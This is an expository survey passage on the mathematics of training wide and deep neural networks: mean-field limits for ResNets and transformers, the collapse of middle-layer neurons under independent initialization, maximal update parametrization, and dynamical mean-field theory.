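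For $d$, the equations with one distribution per depth are a gradient flow in the strict metric sense. Barboni and colleagues prove, under smoothness and growth conditions on $f$, that the flow exists for all training times, is unique, and depends continuously on the initial distributions. Along it the loss satisfies

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=-\int_0^1\!\int|v_t(s,\theta)|^2\,\rho_t(s,d\theta)\,ds,$$

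where $v_t$ is the velocity of the neurons. (One of their later propositions leaves out the minus sign in the velocity, which looks like a slip.) The starting distributions don't need to vary smoothly with depth. If each depth has finitely many neurons, the flow is the usual gradient flow of a neural ordinary differential equation, the model of infinitely deep ResNets that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018. As with one hidden layer, finite and infinite widths follow the same equation.

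The metric theory implies that the loss falls, but not how far. Barboni and colleagues prove that the flow reaches a global minimum from suitable starting points with low enough loss. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) lists extending this result to arbitrary starting points as an open problem.

### Depth can do the averaging

In practice, ResNet blocks have finite width and independent random initial weights. Ding and colleagues prove that large finite networks follow the limit without a fixed relation between depth and width, but their result is for a loss with an added penalty. Their initial weights also come from random functions that vary continuously with depth, so neighbouring blocks start with similar weights rather than independent ones.

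Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, removes this restriction and shows that the blocks don't even have to be wide. After a fixed number of gradient descent steps, the output differs from that of the limit by at most a constant times

$$\frac1R+\frac{1}{\sqrt{RM}}$$

with high probability, for a fixed state length $D$. The bound goes to zero as the depth $R$ grows even if each block has a single neuron.

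Depth can replace width because each block changes the state by only about $1/R$. A hundred consecutive blocks out of 10,000 act on almost the same state, so their contributions average out as if they belonged to one wide block. In the linear example, suppose each block has one neuron whose initial weight is randomly 1 or −1. The initial output is then a product of factors $1+\theta_l/R$, and its limit is 1. It typically deviates from 1 by 0.1 with 100 blocks and by 0.01 with 10,000 blocks.

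Chizat compares this with mini-batch SGD, with $1/R$ as the step size $\varepsilon$ and $M$ as the batch size $B$. For $T=1$, the two terms of the bound match the order-$\varepsilon$ discretization error and the noise of size $\sqrt{\varepsilon T/B}$ that we found for SGD. Chizat also tested the formula on a ResNet with tanh neurons and a state of length 10, trained on ten random input-output pairs. After 100 training steps, $0.15/R+0.22/\sqrt{RM}$ fitted the measured errors well. This gives 0.024 for 100 blocks of one neuron and 0.037 for ten blocks of ten neurons, although both networks have the same number of neurons. The task is tiny, but checking the formula late in training, when the loss is already near zero, is a stronger test than checking it at initialization.

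In this analysis, Chizat represents the weights at depth $s$ as a random variable $Z(s)$ rather than as a distribution, and training is gradient descent in the mean-square distance, with a learning rate proportional to $RM$. Chizat argues that distributions are attractive with one hidden layer because they make the loss convex, but that this advantage disappears in ResNets. Random functions keep the geometry of ordinary training and let us follow individual weights. For residual networks, the flow over functions and the flow over distributions therefore describe the same training, whereas for fully connected deep networks only the flow over functions is available.

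The limit also depends on the factor $1/(RM)$. Chizat studies blocks multiplied by an extra factor $\alpha$ that grows with the network, but more slowly than $\sqrt{RM}$, with initial weights whose average contribution is zero. The weights then move by only about $1/\alpha$, and the limit depends linearly on their changes within each block. The weight distributions therefore hardly change, much as in the kernel limit.

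### Transformers and longer states

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are residual networks that process a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words. Their attention blocks combine the outputs of several heads, each mixing information between tokens using its own weights. If the block averages its heads, the heads can be treated like neurons. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) uses this to extend the conditional flow to attention.

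The state is now a whole population of tokens, because attention makes each token's path depend on all the others. Two kinds of distribution therefore evolve. The token distribution $\mu(s)$ changes with depth, according to

$$\partial_s\mu(s)+\nabla\cdot\big(\mu(s)\,\Phi_{\rho(s,\cdot)}[\mu(s)]\big)=0,$$

where $\Phi_{\rho(s,\cdot)}[\mu(s)]$ is the average output of the heads at depth $s$. The distribution of heads $\rho_t(s,\cdot)$ changes with training time and, as in other ResNets, moves only within its depth. The adjoint variable has to record how the loss responds to every token, so it becomes a vector-valued measure over tokens. They prove that the gradient flow exists and is unique if the matrices that scale the heads' outputs are bounded at the start. Their results don't depend on the number of tokens, but the model consists of attention blocks only, with a modified form of attention.

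All of these limits keep the length $D$ of the state fixed. If $D$ grows as well, each neuron's list of weights gets longer and $\rho_t(s,\cdot)$ no longer lives in a fixed space. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, treat this case for blocks with one hidden layer, with initial weights scaled to suit large $D$. After a fixed number of steps, the distance from the limit is of order

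$$\frac1R+\sqrt{\frac{D}{RM}}+\frac1{\sqrt D},$$

provided that $D$ grows no faster than $M$ and $M$ at least as fast as $\log R$. The output still becomes deterministic, but the entries of the state become independent copies of a random process in $s$.

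## Independent initial weights and the collapse of middle layers

In practice, a network's initial weights are drawn independently at random. When a fully connected network with four or more layers of weights is initialized this way under the mean-field scaling, all neurons in a middle layer compute the same function of the input in the infinite-width limit, and they continue to do so throughout training. If the initial weights also have mean zero, as they usually do, the infinitely wide network may not train at all.

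### Four layers of weights

Take $L=4$, without offsets, and start from the mean-field ODEs with neuron labels. Let $\bar w_i$ be the mean of the initial weights in layer $i$. As in a network with two hidden layers, independent connecting weights give every neuron in the second hidden layer the same initial pre-activation:

$$H_2(0,x,c_2)=\mathbb E_{C_1}\big[w_2(0,C_1,c_2)\,\varphi(w_1(0,C_1)\cdot x)\big]=\bar w_2\;\mathbb E_{C_1}\big[\varphi(w_1(0,C_1)\cdot x)\big].$$

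Exact independence requires infinitely many labels. For the embedding that uses lists of $M$ random weights, Nguyen and Pham bound the resulting error by a constant times $M^{-0.499}$ and then let $M$ grow.

To see that this persists during training, suppose that $H_2$ is the same for all $c_2$ up to time $t$. The velocity of a weight in layer 3 is $-\mathbb E[\Delta_3(c_3)\,\varphi(H_2)]$, which doesn't depend on $c_2$ either. So

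$$w_3(t,c_2,c_3)=w_3(0,c_2,c_3)+S_3(t,c_3)$$

for some shift $S_3$. The error signal of a neuron in the second hidden layer is then

$$\Delta_2(c_2)=\varphi'(H_2)\,\mathbb E_{C_3}\big[w_3(t,c_2,C_3)\,\Delta_3(C_3)\big]=\varphi'(H_2)\,\mathbb E_{C_3}\big[(\bar w_3+S_3(t,C_3))\,\Delta_3(C_3)\big],$$

again the same for all $c_2$. The weights entering the layer therefore shift by an amount $S_2(t,c_1)$ that depends only on the lower neuron, and

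$$H_2(t,x)=\mathbb E_{C_1}\big[(\bar w_2+S_2(t,C_1))\,\varphi(w_1(t,C_1)\cdot x)\big].$$

These formulas are consistent with our starting assumption, so they describe a solution of the mean-field ODEs. Since the ODEs have only one solution, the neurons of the second hidden layer agree at all times.

The pre-activations in the third hidden layer are $(\bar w_3+S_3(t,c_3))\,\varphi(H_2(t,x))$, so they differ between neurons only by a factor that does not depend on the input. The output of the network therefore depends on the input only through the single number $H_2(t,x)$. With one output, this need not restrict what the network can represent, because $H_2$ is itself the output of a network with one hidden layer. But in a network that sorts images into ten classes, all ten outputs would be functions of the same number.

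### Five layers and more

With $L=5$, the same argument gives one common pre-activation and one common error signal for each of the second and third hidden layers. The weights between these two layers then follow

$$\partial_t w_3(t,c_2,c_3)=-\,\mathbb E\big[\Delta_3\,\varphi(H_2)\big],$$

which contains no labels at all. If both layers have 1,000 neurons, a million weights move in lockstep. Weights that start at 3 and −1 might be at 3.2 and −0.8 some time later. The histogram of the layer's weights slides along without changing shape, and only its mean affects the next layer, so the layer effectively has one trainable parameter. Nguyen and Pham's theorem on this requires that a weight's update doesn't depend on the weight's own value. This holds for ordinary training, but not with a penalty on the size of the weights, which also pulls each weight towards zero.

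The weights of layers 2 and 4 still shift by different amounts, depending on the outer weights they connect to. This matches the factorization that Araújo and colleagues proved with frozen outer layers. Nguyen and Pham credit them with noticing the effect first, and show that it also occurs when all layers train.

In general, the neurons agree in hidden layers 2 to $L-2$, and the weights shift by a common amount in layers 3 to $L-2$:

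| Layers of weights | Hidden layers whose neurons agree | Weight layers with a common shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | none |
| 4 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 to 5 | 3 to 5 |

For a finite network, Nguyen and Pham prove that over any fixed training time, the root mean square distance between the neurons' pre-activations and the common function goes to zero as the narrowest layer grows and the step size shrinks. Fang and colleagues prove a version for gradient descent that covers the largest difference between any two neurons in the layer, for the same range of layers.

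### Why three layers escape

With $L=3$, the neurons of the second hidden layer also start with a common pre-activation. But their error signals are not averaged over a layer of neurons, because the next layer is the output. The error signal of neuron $c_2$ is $\varphi'(H_2)\,w_3(c_2,1)\,(\hat y-y)$, which contains the neuron's own last-layer weight.

Suppose two such neurons have last-layer weights 1 and −1, the slope $\varphi'$ is 1, and the error is −0.5. Their error signals are −0.5 and 0.5. The weight from a lower neuron that outputs 1 therefore grows at a rate of 0.5 for one neuron and falls at the same rate for the other, so the two neurons separate immediately. In a network with four layers of weights, each of these neurons would feed the whole third hidden layer through independent random weights, and their error signals, averaged over that layer, would be the same.

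A hidden layer collapses when it has a hidden layer on each side. Neurons in the first hidden layer stay distinct because each has its own input weights, and those in the last can differ because each has its own output weights.

### What biases change

Biases, which we have left out so far, can let neurons in a middle layer compute different functions. If each neuron has a bias $b_i(c_i)$, added outside the average, the function it computes depends on its initial bias. Nguyen and Pham find that the neurons collapse to a single function only if all biases in a layer start at the same value, such as zero. If the initial biases are random, neurons with equal initial biases still compute the same function, but others can differ.

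For example, suppose two tanh neurons in the second hidden layer have biases 0 and 1, and the common average is 0.5. Their pre-activations are 0.5 and 1.5, where the slope of tanh is 0.79 and 0.18. Their error signals therefore differ by a factor of about 4, so their incoming weights move at different speeds. Over time, the functions they compute are no longer just shifted copies of each other.

### Weights with mean zero

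So far, the common pre-activation could be any function of the input. If the initial weights have mean zero, it is zero. Suppose also that $\varphi(0)=0$, as for ReLU and tanh, and leave out the biases again. With $L=4$, the forward pass at time zero gives

$$H_2=\bar w_2\,\mathbb E_{C_1}\big[\varphi(w_1\cdot x)\big]=0,\qquad H_3=\bar w_3\,\varphi(H_2)=0,\qquad \hat y=0.$$

The weights of layers 3 and 4 have zero velocity because the neurons below them output $\varphi(0)=0$. The weights of layers 1 and 2 have zero velocity because the error signal $\Delta_2$ contains the factor $\bar w_3=0$. So the network starts at a stationary point of the loss and stays there, regardless of the data.

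With $L=3$, the output also starts at zero, but the weights between the hidden layers have velocity $\varphi'(0)\,w_3(c_2,1)\,\mathbb E[y\,\varphi(w_1\cdot x)]$. This is nonzero whenever $\varphi'(0)\neq 0$ and the labels are correlated with the first layer's outputs, so a three-layer tanh network can start to learn.

Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021), in *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, prove the corresponding result for SGD with steps of fixed size. They call mean-field scaling an "integrable parameterization" because a sum of $n$ terms of size $1/n$ stays bounded even when the terms don't cancel. They assume that the initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and that $\varphi$ is smooth with $\varphi(0)=0$. With the usual layerwise learning rates, the output after any fixed number of steps then converges to zero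 as the width grows. The theorem requires at least four layers of weights (three hidden layers), although the abstract says "more than four layers". It excludes ReLU, but ReLU networks appear to behave the same way in the experiments.

Golikov expected that activation functions that are nonzero at zero would avoid this problem. Hajjar and colleagues note that with such functions the first step changes the output, but by the same amount for every input.

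### How far a finite network is from the stationary point

A finite network isn't exactly at the stationary point, because its random weights don't average to zero. Each of the $L-2$ layers of weights between hidden layers initially passes on a fraction $\delta\approx1/\sqrt n$ of the signal it receives, in both the forward and backward passes. The gradient of a weight in one of these layers contains a factor $\delta$ from each of the others, so in the first step the weight moves $\delta^{L-3}$ times as far as it would without the collapse. For first- and last-layer weights, the factor is $\delta^{L-2}$. When $L=3$, $\delta^{L-3}=1$, which agrees with the fact that three-layer networks escape the stationary point.

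The fractions grow during training, so we can estimate how long the network takes to leave the stationary point. For activation functions with a nonzero slope at zero, $\delta$ grows at a rate of about $\delta^{L-3}$. With four layers this growth is exponential, and $\delta$ reaches order one after a time proportional to $\log n$. With more layers the time is roughly $n^{(L-4)/2}$, which at width 1,024 is 32 time units for $L=5$ and about 33,000 for $L=7$. This rough estimate ignores constants, but it explains how a finite network can eventually learn even though a network in the limit never does.

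Hajjar and colleagues trained a network with $L=7$ and hidden layers of width 1,024 on MNIST. They used 600 steps with a base step size of 0.01, which is 6 units of time. They tried ReLU, tanh and two smooth relatives of ReLU, GeLU and ELU. In all four cases the loss didn't move, and the test accuracy was 9.8%, about what guessing among ten digits gives.

### Weights or biases that keep a signal alive

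The simplest way off the stationary point is to draw the weights around a nonzero mean, but this brings back the collapse of the previous sections. Hajjar and colleagues prove it again for this case with a different technique, and get the same ranges of layers as Nguyen and Pham. They also show how little the common pre-activation contains at the start. For ReLU neurons with standard Gaussian input weights and biases, and mean weight 1 in layer 2, it is

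$$H_2(0,x)=\sqrt{\frac{|x|^2+1}{2\pi}}.$$

So at first the network can't distinguish two images of the same overall brightness, measured by the length $|x|$ of the input.

They also tried random biases without the factor $1/n$, while keeping the weights at mean zero. The neurons then start out different, but each middle neuron's pre-activation equals its own bias and doesn't depend on the input. Even with larger learning rates in the first step, that step's updates to layers 3 and above don't depend on the training input, and the random biases still dominate the pre-activations later.

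The table gives the test accuracy of each variant with its best activation function, averaged over five runs. On CIFAR-10, Hajjar and colleagues used grey-scale images and 1,200 steps.

| Initial weights and learning rates | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean zero, mean-field rates | 9.8% | not reported |
| Random biases without the factor $1/n$ | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Nonzero mean | 20.9% | 15.4% |
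| Mean zero, very large first step | 96.4% | 38.3% |
| μP | 97.5% | 41.9% |

The low accuracy with a nonzero mean suggests that the collapse is harmful, although the runs were short, used a single base step size, and ended while the loss was still falling slowly. The last row shows μP, which uses larger initial weights, for reference.

### Very large learning rates for one step

The most successful remedy in these experiments uses larger learning rates to compensate for the tiny gradients of the first step. By the estimate above, the rates must be $n^{(L-3)/2}$ times larger than usual between hidden layers and $n^{(L-2)/2}$ times larger in the first and last layers, which is about a million and 34 million times larger in the tested network. Hajjar and colleagues derive the exact powers, which depend on the activation function. The powers given here are for ReLU.

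After this step, the middle layers pass on signals of normal size, so the gradients are no longer tiny and the learning rates have to return to their usual values. Keeping the large learning rates would make the pre-activations explode. Hajjar and colleagues prove that, for networks with at least four layers of weights and activation functions such as the square of ReLU, no learning rates that stay constant over time can give updates of order one in both of the first two steps.

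The first step amplifies the random fluctuations of size $1/\sqrt n$ that the mean-field limit leaves out, so the mean-field ODEs started at time zero can't describe the result. Hajjar and colleagues show that the network behaves like a μP network whose initial weights between the hidden layers are removed after the first step.

A drawback is that each middle weight matrix then consists of little more than its first update, whose rank is at most the number of examples in the first batch. With a single example, every neuron in a layer would have the same incoming weights up to a factor. Hajjar and colleagues used batches of 512 and adjusted the size of the first step until the pre-activations in the second step averaged about 1.

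The method still failed with ReLU, with accuracies of 11.3% on MNIST and 10.0% on CIFAR-10, against 95.4% and 40.7% under μP. To find out why, Hajjar and colleagues measured the rank of the pre-activations on 5,000 MNIST images after the first step. With ReLU, the rank fell to 1 in the last layers, so the pre-activations there barely distinguished the images. The rank stayed much higher with the other three activation functions. The loss of the initial weights is a plausible cause, but Hajjar and colleagues leave open why ReLU is so much more sensitive.

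### Correlated weights and skip connections

The collapse at $L=4$ depends on each lower neuron's outgoing weights being independent of its input weights, and correlated initial weights remove the collapse. Suppose the input is 1, and half the lower neurons have input weight 1 and half have −1, so that with ReLU they output 1 and 0. Suppose also that one upper neuron has weight 3 on the lower neurons that output 1 and weight −1 on the others, and another upper neuron has the reverse. Their pre-activations are 1.5 and −0.5. If each upper neuron's weights of 3 and −1 were instead assigned at random, regardless of the lower neurons' input weights, both pre-activations would be 0.5.

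Correlations of this kind can keep the neurons distinct at any depth. Nguyen and Pham use them to prove convergence to the lowest loss for deep networks, through a property they call bidirectional diversity. The correlations must extend through all the layers, which requires an initialization that nobody uses by default. The least-squares construction of Fang and colleagues is one such initialization, but it needs an extra computation on the training set before training starts.

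Skip connections can prevent the collapse while keeping the initial weights independent, but plain fully connected networks do not have them. In a residual network where each neuron adds its previous value to the new average, two neurons with values 2 and −1 that both receive 0.5 end up at 2.5 and −0.5. Differences between neurons in the first hidden layer therefore persist in later layers, even if every block adds the same amount to all neurons. Nguyen and Pham point out that in the residual network of Fang and colleagues, the architecture carries the diversity of the first layer to the second-last one, whereas with correlated weights the training dynamics preserve it.

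### Where the collapse applies

The collapse occurs in networks that combine independent initial weights of fixed size with averaging at every layer. It doesn't occur in ordinary wide networks because their initial weights are larger, of order $\sqrt n$ in the notation used here. Weights of this size give pre-activations of order one, so the neurons of every hidden layer start out different, however wide the layer is.

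In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) also attribute the vanishing signals and gradients to the standard mean-field scalings in deep architectures. They contrast these scalings with μP, under which features keep changing by a finite amount at infinite width.

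## Larger initial weights: maximal update parametrization and dynamical mean-field theory

Independent initial weights of fixed size average out between wide hidden layers, so the neurons of a middle layer all end up computing the same function. The common fix is to make the initial weights between hidden layers larger by a factor of $\sqrt n$ and keep the mean-field learning rates. Each neuron then starts with its own random pre-activation, and training changes it by an amount comparable to its initial size. Yang and Hu (2020) introduced this choice as the maximal update parametrization (μP) in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*.

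### Noise and learning of the same size

Write each weight between two hidden layers as its initial value plus the change since then, $w_i(k,j)=w_i^0(k,j)+\delta w_i(k,j)$. If all hidden layers have width $n$, the pre-activation splits into a random part and a learned part:

$$h_i(j)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n w_i^0(k,j)\,\varphi(h_{i-1}(k))+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\delta w_i(k,j)\,\varphi(h_{i-1}(k)).$$

The terms of the first sum have random signs, so the sum is only about $\sqrt n$ times as large as a single term. The terms of the second sum add up, because each weight has changed in proportion to the lower neuron's own past outputs. With the mean-field learning rates, $\delta w_i$ is of order one after one unit of training time. At width 10,000 this gives:

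| Typical initial weight | Random part | Learned part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean-field scaling) | 0.01 | 1 |
| 100 (μP) | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

Under μP, a weight that starts near 100 moves by only about 1. This 1% change is enough to alter the pre-activation substantially, because 10,000 such changes all shift it in the same direction.

### Initial variances and learning rates

Written for ordinary code, without the division by the width, and leaving out constants, the three choices are:

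| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, mean-field | Initial variance, μP | SGD learning rate, mean-field and μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $\varepsilon n$ |
| Between hidden layers | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Last hidden layer to output | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ | $1/n^2$ | $\varepsilon/n$ |

The standard parametrization, the default in PyTorch, uses one learning rate for all layers. A network with one hidden layer has no weights between hidden layers, so μP and the mean-field scaling are the same for it.

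To check the μP column, start from the output. The output weights are of order $1/n$, so the derivative of the output with respect to a pre-activation in the last hidden layer is also of order $1/n$. One layer further down, a neuron's derivative is a sum of $n$ terms of size $n^{-1/2}\times n^{-1}$ with random signs, which is again of order $1/n$. One step of SGD then has these effects:

| Weights | Gradient of one weight | Change of one weight | Change of the next pre-activation |
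|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1/n$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | $\varepsilon/n$ | $n\times\varepsilon/n=\varepsilon$ |
| Output | $1$ | $\varepsilon/n$ | $n\times\varepsilon/n=\varepsilon$ |

After $1/\varepsilon$ steps, every layer has moved the pre-activations above it by order one.

The output weights must be smaller than in the standard parametrization because training correlates the last hidden layer with them. Yang and Hu show this with a linear network $\hat y=V\bar h$, $\bar h=Wh$, in which SGD updates only the middle matrix $W$ with learning rate $\lambda$. One step changes the upper layer $\bar h$ by a multiple of $\lambda|h|^2V$ and the output by a multiple of $\lambda|V|^2|h|^2$, where $|h|^2$ is of order $n$. In the standard parametrization $|V|^2$ is of order one, so $\lambda$ can be at most of order $1/n$ if the output change is to stay bounded. The upper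 neurons then move by only order $1/\sqrt n$, as in the kernel limit. Under μP, $|V|^2$ is of order $1/n$, so the output change stays bounded with a learning rate of order one, and the upper neurons move by order one.

They also tested the prediction on ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10 at several widths. The largest learning rate that worked fell like $1/n$ in the standard parametrization and stayed constant under μP.

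### Features or a fixed kernel

Yang and Hu classify all parametrizations in which the initial weights and learning rates are powers of the width. They discard those whose pre-activations or outputs blow up as the network gets wider, and those whose output never changes during training. For the rest, they prove that in the infinite-width limit, training either changes the last hidden layer's features or amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem assumes tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU. It fails for linear neurons, since training only the first layer of a linear network with one hidden layer does both.

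Every limit in which features change starts from an output of exactly zero, but a zero initial output does not guarantee that features change, as we saw with outputs divided by $n^{3/4}$. Among the stable parametrizations, μP is the only one in which the updates of every layer and the initial output weights all have a finite, nonzero effect on the output. Its updates are "maximal" in this sense.

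μP is useful in practice because settings that work at one width should keep working at a larger one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses this property to tune large networks by tuning small ones, and *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the theory to adaptive optimizers, which rescale each weight's gradient. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count μP among the field's main successes in separating a training setting from the rest of the training process.

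### A signal that returns through the same weights

In the notation with averages, the middle weights now grow with the width, so neuronal embeddings no longer apply. A neuron's pre-activation still has a limit, so we can track pre-activations and backward signals instead of the middle weights.

To do this rigorously, Yang and Hu write all of training as a "tensor program", a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each coordinate. By a theorem from earlier papers in the same series, when the width is large, the coordinates of every vector in such a program behave like independent draws from a distribution that one can compute step by step.

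The difficult part is that the forward pass multiplies by a random matrix $W$ and the backward pass by its transpose $W^\top$. Let the entries of $W$ be independent with variance $1/n$, and send a signal $z$ back through $W^\top$ and then forward through $W$. Coordinate $\alpha$ of the result is

$$(WW^\top z)_\alpha=z_\alpha\sum_\beta W_{\alpha\beta}^2+\sum_\beta\sum_{\gamma\ne\alpha}W_{\alpha\beta}W_{\gamma\beta}z_\gamma.$$

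The sum of squares approaches 1, so the first term is a copy of the original signal, and the second term is approximately Gaussian noise. If the backward pass used an independent matrix, only the noise would remain. Training uses the same matrix in both directions. Each lower neuron moves in the direction of the backward signal it received through $W^\top$, and its changed output then passes forward through $W$, so each upper neuron receives a contribution from its own past signals.

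### The self-consistent equations for two hidden layers

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) derives equations for the same limit with dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method physicists developed for disordered magnetic materials. DMFT describes one typical unit moving under random noise, where the statistics of the noise are averages over all such units. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) presents DMFT as the way to describe learned representations beyond the fixed-kernel regime.

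Take $L=3$, $m$ training examples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and gradient descent in continuous time on $\tfrac12\sum_p(\hat y_p-y_p)^2$. Let $e_p(t)=y_p-\hat y_p(t)$ be the error on example $p$, and let $K_{pq}=x_p\cdot x_q$. Superscripts number the hidden layers. For each example $p$, a neuron in layer $\ell$ has a pre-activation $h^\ell_p(t)$ and a backward signal $z^\ell_p(t)$, which is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the neuron's output, rescaled to order one. Let $g^\ell_p=\varphi'(h^\ell_p)\,z^\ell_p$.

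By the particle ODEs, the weight from lower neuron $k$ to upper neuron $j$ is its initial value plus the integral over $s$ of $\sum_q e_q(s)\,\varphi(h^1_q(s))\,g^2_q(s)$, with the first factor taken at neuron $k$ and the second at $j$. Multiplying by $\varphi(h^1_p(t))$ and averaging over the lower neurons turns the two lower outputs into an average product, $\Phi^1_{pq}(t,s)$. The same steps for the other weights, with the echoes included, give

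$$h^1_p(t)=u^1_p+\int_0^t\sum_q e_q(s)\,K_{pq}\,g^1_q(s)\,ds,$$

$$z^1_p(t)=r^1_p(t)+\int_0^t\sum_q\big[B_{pq}(t,s)+e_q(s)\,G^2_{pq}(t,s)\big]\varphi(h^1_q(s))\,ds,$$

$$h^2_p(t)=u^2_p(t)+\int_0^t\sum_q\big[A_{pq}(t,s)+e_q(s)\,\Phi^1_{pq}(t,s)\big]g^2_q(s)\,ds,$$

$$z^2(t)=r^2+\int_0^t\sum_q e_q(s)\,\varphi(h^2_q(s))\,ds.$$

The signal $z^2$ is simply the neuron's last-layer weight, so it is the same for all examples. The terms $u$ and $r$ are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, and they represent the initial weights. The noise $u^1$ has covariance $K_{pq}$ and $r^2$ has variance 1, and neither changes over time. The other two pass through the random middle matrix, and their covariances are the correlation functions, or kernels, of the neighbouring layer:

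$$\langle u^2_p(t)\,u^2_q(s)\rangle=\Phi^1_{pq}(t,s),\qquad\langle r^1_p(t)\,r^1_q(s)\rangle=G^2_{pq}(t,s),$$

$$\Phi^\ell_{pq}(t,s)=\big\langle\varphi(h^\ell_p(t))\,\varphi(h^\ell_q(s))\big\rangle,\qquad G^\ell_{pq}(t,s)=\big\langle g^\ell_p(t)\,g^\ell_q(s)\big\rangle.$$

Angle brackets average over the neurons of a layer. The echoes appear through the response functions

$$A_{pq}(t,s)=\Big\langle\frac{\delta\varphi(h^1_p(t))}{\delta r^1_q(s)}\Big\rangle,\qquad B_{pq}(t,s)=\Big\langle\frac{\delta g^2_p(t)}{\delta u^2_q(s)}\Big\rangle.$$

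$A$ measures how much a small disturbance of a lower neuron's backward noise at time $s$ changes its output at a later time $t$, and $B$ does the same for the upper neuron's forward noise and its backward signal. Finally, the outputs start at zero and follow

$$\frac{d\hat y_p}{dt}=\sum_q\big[G^1_{pq}(t,t)K_{pq}+G^2_{pq}(t,t)\Phi^1_{pq}(t,t)+\Phi^2_{pq}(t,t)\big]e_q(t).$$

The bracket is the neural tangent kernel, which now changes during training. The system is closed because the kernels and responses determine the distribution of the neurons' trajectories, which in turn determines the kernels and responses.

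### How much the echo matters

One gradient step in a linear network shows the size of the response term. There is one training example with $K=1$ and target 1, the step size is 0.5, and all kernels start at 1. After the step, a lower neuron's pre-activation is $u^1+0.5\,r^1$, so its mean square is 1.25. For an upper neuron, the noise $u^2$ now has variance 1.25. The weight updates add $0.5\,r^2$ and the response term adds another $0.5\,r^2$, so the mean square is $1.25+1=2.25$. Without the response term it would be $1.25+0.25=1.5$.

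Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, prove a closed formula for this first step at any depth. The increase in the kernel of hidden layer $\ell$ is proportional to $\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)/6$, which is 1, 5 and 14 for the first three hidden layers. The increases of 0.25 and 1.25 in the example have the same 1 to 5 ratio. So every layer's features move by a finite amount in a single step, and the deeper layers move more. They also point out that DMFT describes the learned features only implicitly, as the solution of a system of equations, which is why explicit formulas like theirs are useful.

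Dropping the response terms is a common approximation, and Bordelon and Pehlevan find that it works early in training or when features change little. In linear networks with five hidden layers and strong feature learning, it underestimates how much the kernels change.

They control the strength of feature learning with a constant $\gamma_0$ that multiplies every integral in the equations for $h$ and $z$. At $\gamma_0=1$ the system is the one above. As $\gamma_0$ goes to zero the integrals vanish, the neurons keep their initial pre-activations, and the kernel limit returns. For a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal size, the remaining error $e$ obeys

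$$\frac{de}{dt}=-2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2(y-e)^2}\;e,$$

where $y$ is the size of the target. With $y=1$, the error decays at rate 2 throughout when $\gamma_0=0$. When $\gamma_0=1$, the rate climbs from 2 to 2.83 as the features align with the target.

### Solving the equations by repeated guessing

For nonlinear networks the averages have no closed form. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the system on a grid of $T$ points in time, with a procedure much like the fixed-point argument of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos for one hidden layer:

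1. Guess all the kernels and response functions.
2. Compute the tangent kernel from them and solve for the outputs, which gives the errors $e_p(t)$.
3. For each layer, draw many samples of the noise $u$ and $r$ with the current covariances. Each sample stands for one neuron.
4. Solve the equations for $h$ and $z$ along each sample, forward in time.
5. Average over the samples to get new kernels, and average the derivatives to get new responses.
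6. Mix these with the old values and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

The new estimate gets a weight of 0.6 in the mixture, which reduces the number of samples needed. With three hidden layers, about 15 rounds are usually enough. For a tanh network with three hidden layers of width 2,500, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images, the solution reproduced the distribution of pre-activations at the end of training.

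The drawback is that memory grows like $m^2T^2$ and running time like $m^3T^3$, because each kernel is a matrix with a row and a column for every combination of example and time point. With 100 time points, ten images give 1,000 rows. The full MNIST training set would give six million, and a single kernel would have $3.6\times10^{13}$ entries. The procedure takes less memory and time than training an actual network only if the network's width is much larger than $mT$.

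### Comparison with the mean-field ODEs

| | Mean-field ODEs | Yang and Hu | Bordelon and Pehlevan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial middle weights, with sums divided by $n$ | Order 1 | Order $\sqrt n$ | Order $\sqrt n$ |
| Description of a neuron | Fixed label and weight functions | Random pre-activations and backward signals at every step | The same in continuous time |
| Data | Average over the data distribution | Any given sequence of examples | Fixed training set |
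| Step size | Goes to zero | Fixed | Goes to zero, with a discrete-time version |
| Status | Proved, with error bounds | Proved for any depth and a fixed number of steps | Derived by methods from physics |

In all three descriptions, the output of the infinitely wide network is deterministic given the data, and the neurons differ from one another at random. Under the mean-field ODEs, a neuron's label fixes its whole path, whereas in DMFT a neuron keeps receiving noise that its past values don't determine. The initial weights are random only once, but as the lower layer changes, its outputs combine those weights in new ways, and $\Phi^1_{pq}(t,s)$ measures how similar the new combination is to the old one.

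With a fixed step size, the examples also no longer average out. Each batch changes the features noticeably, so the limit depends on every past example. After 1,000 steps with batches of 64, each kernel has 64,000 rows, one for each example. If we shrink the steps and draw fresh examples, the sums over past examples should become averages over the data distribution, but this is a second limit in addition to infinite width. Yang and Hu deliberately don't take it, arguing that practitioners use step sizes as large as possible, and that continuous time hides the effect of the batch size and raises questions about the existence of solutions that never arise for discrete steps.

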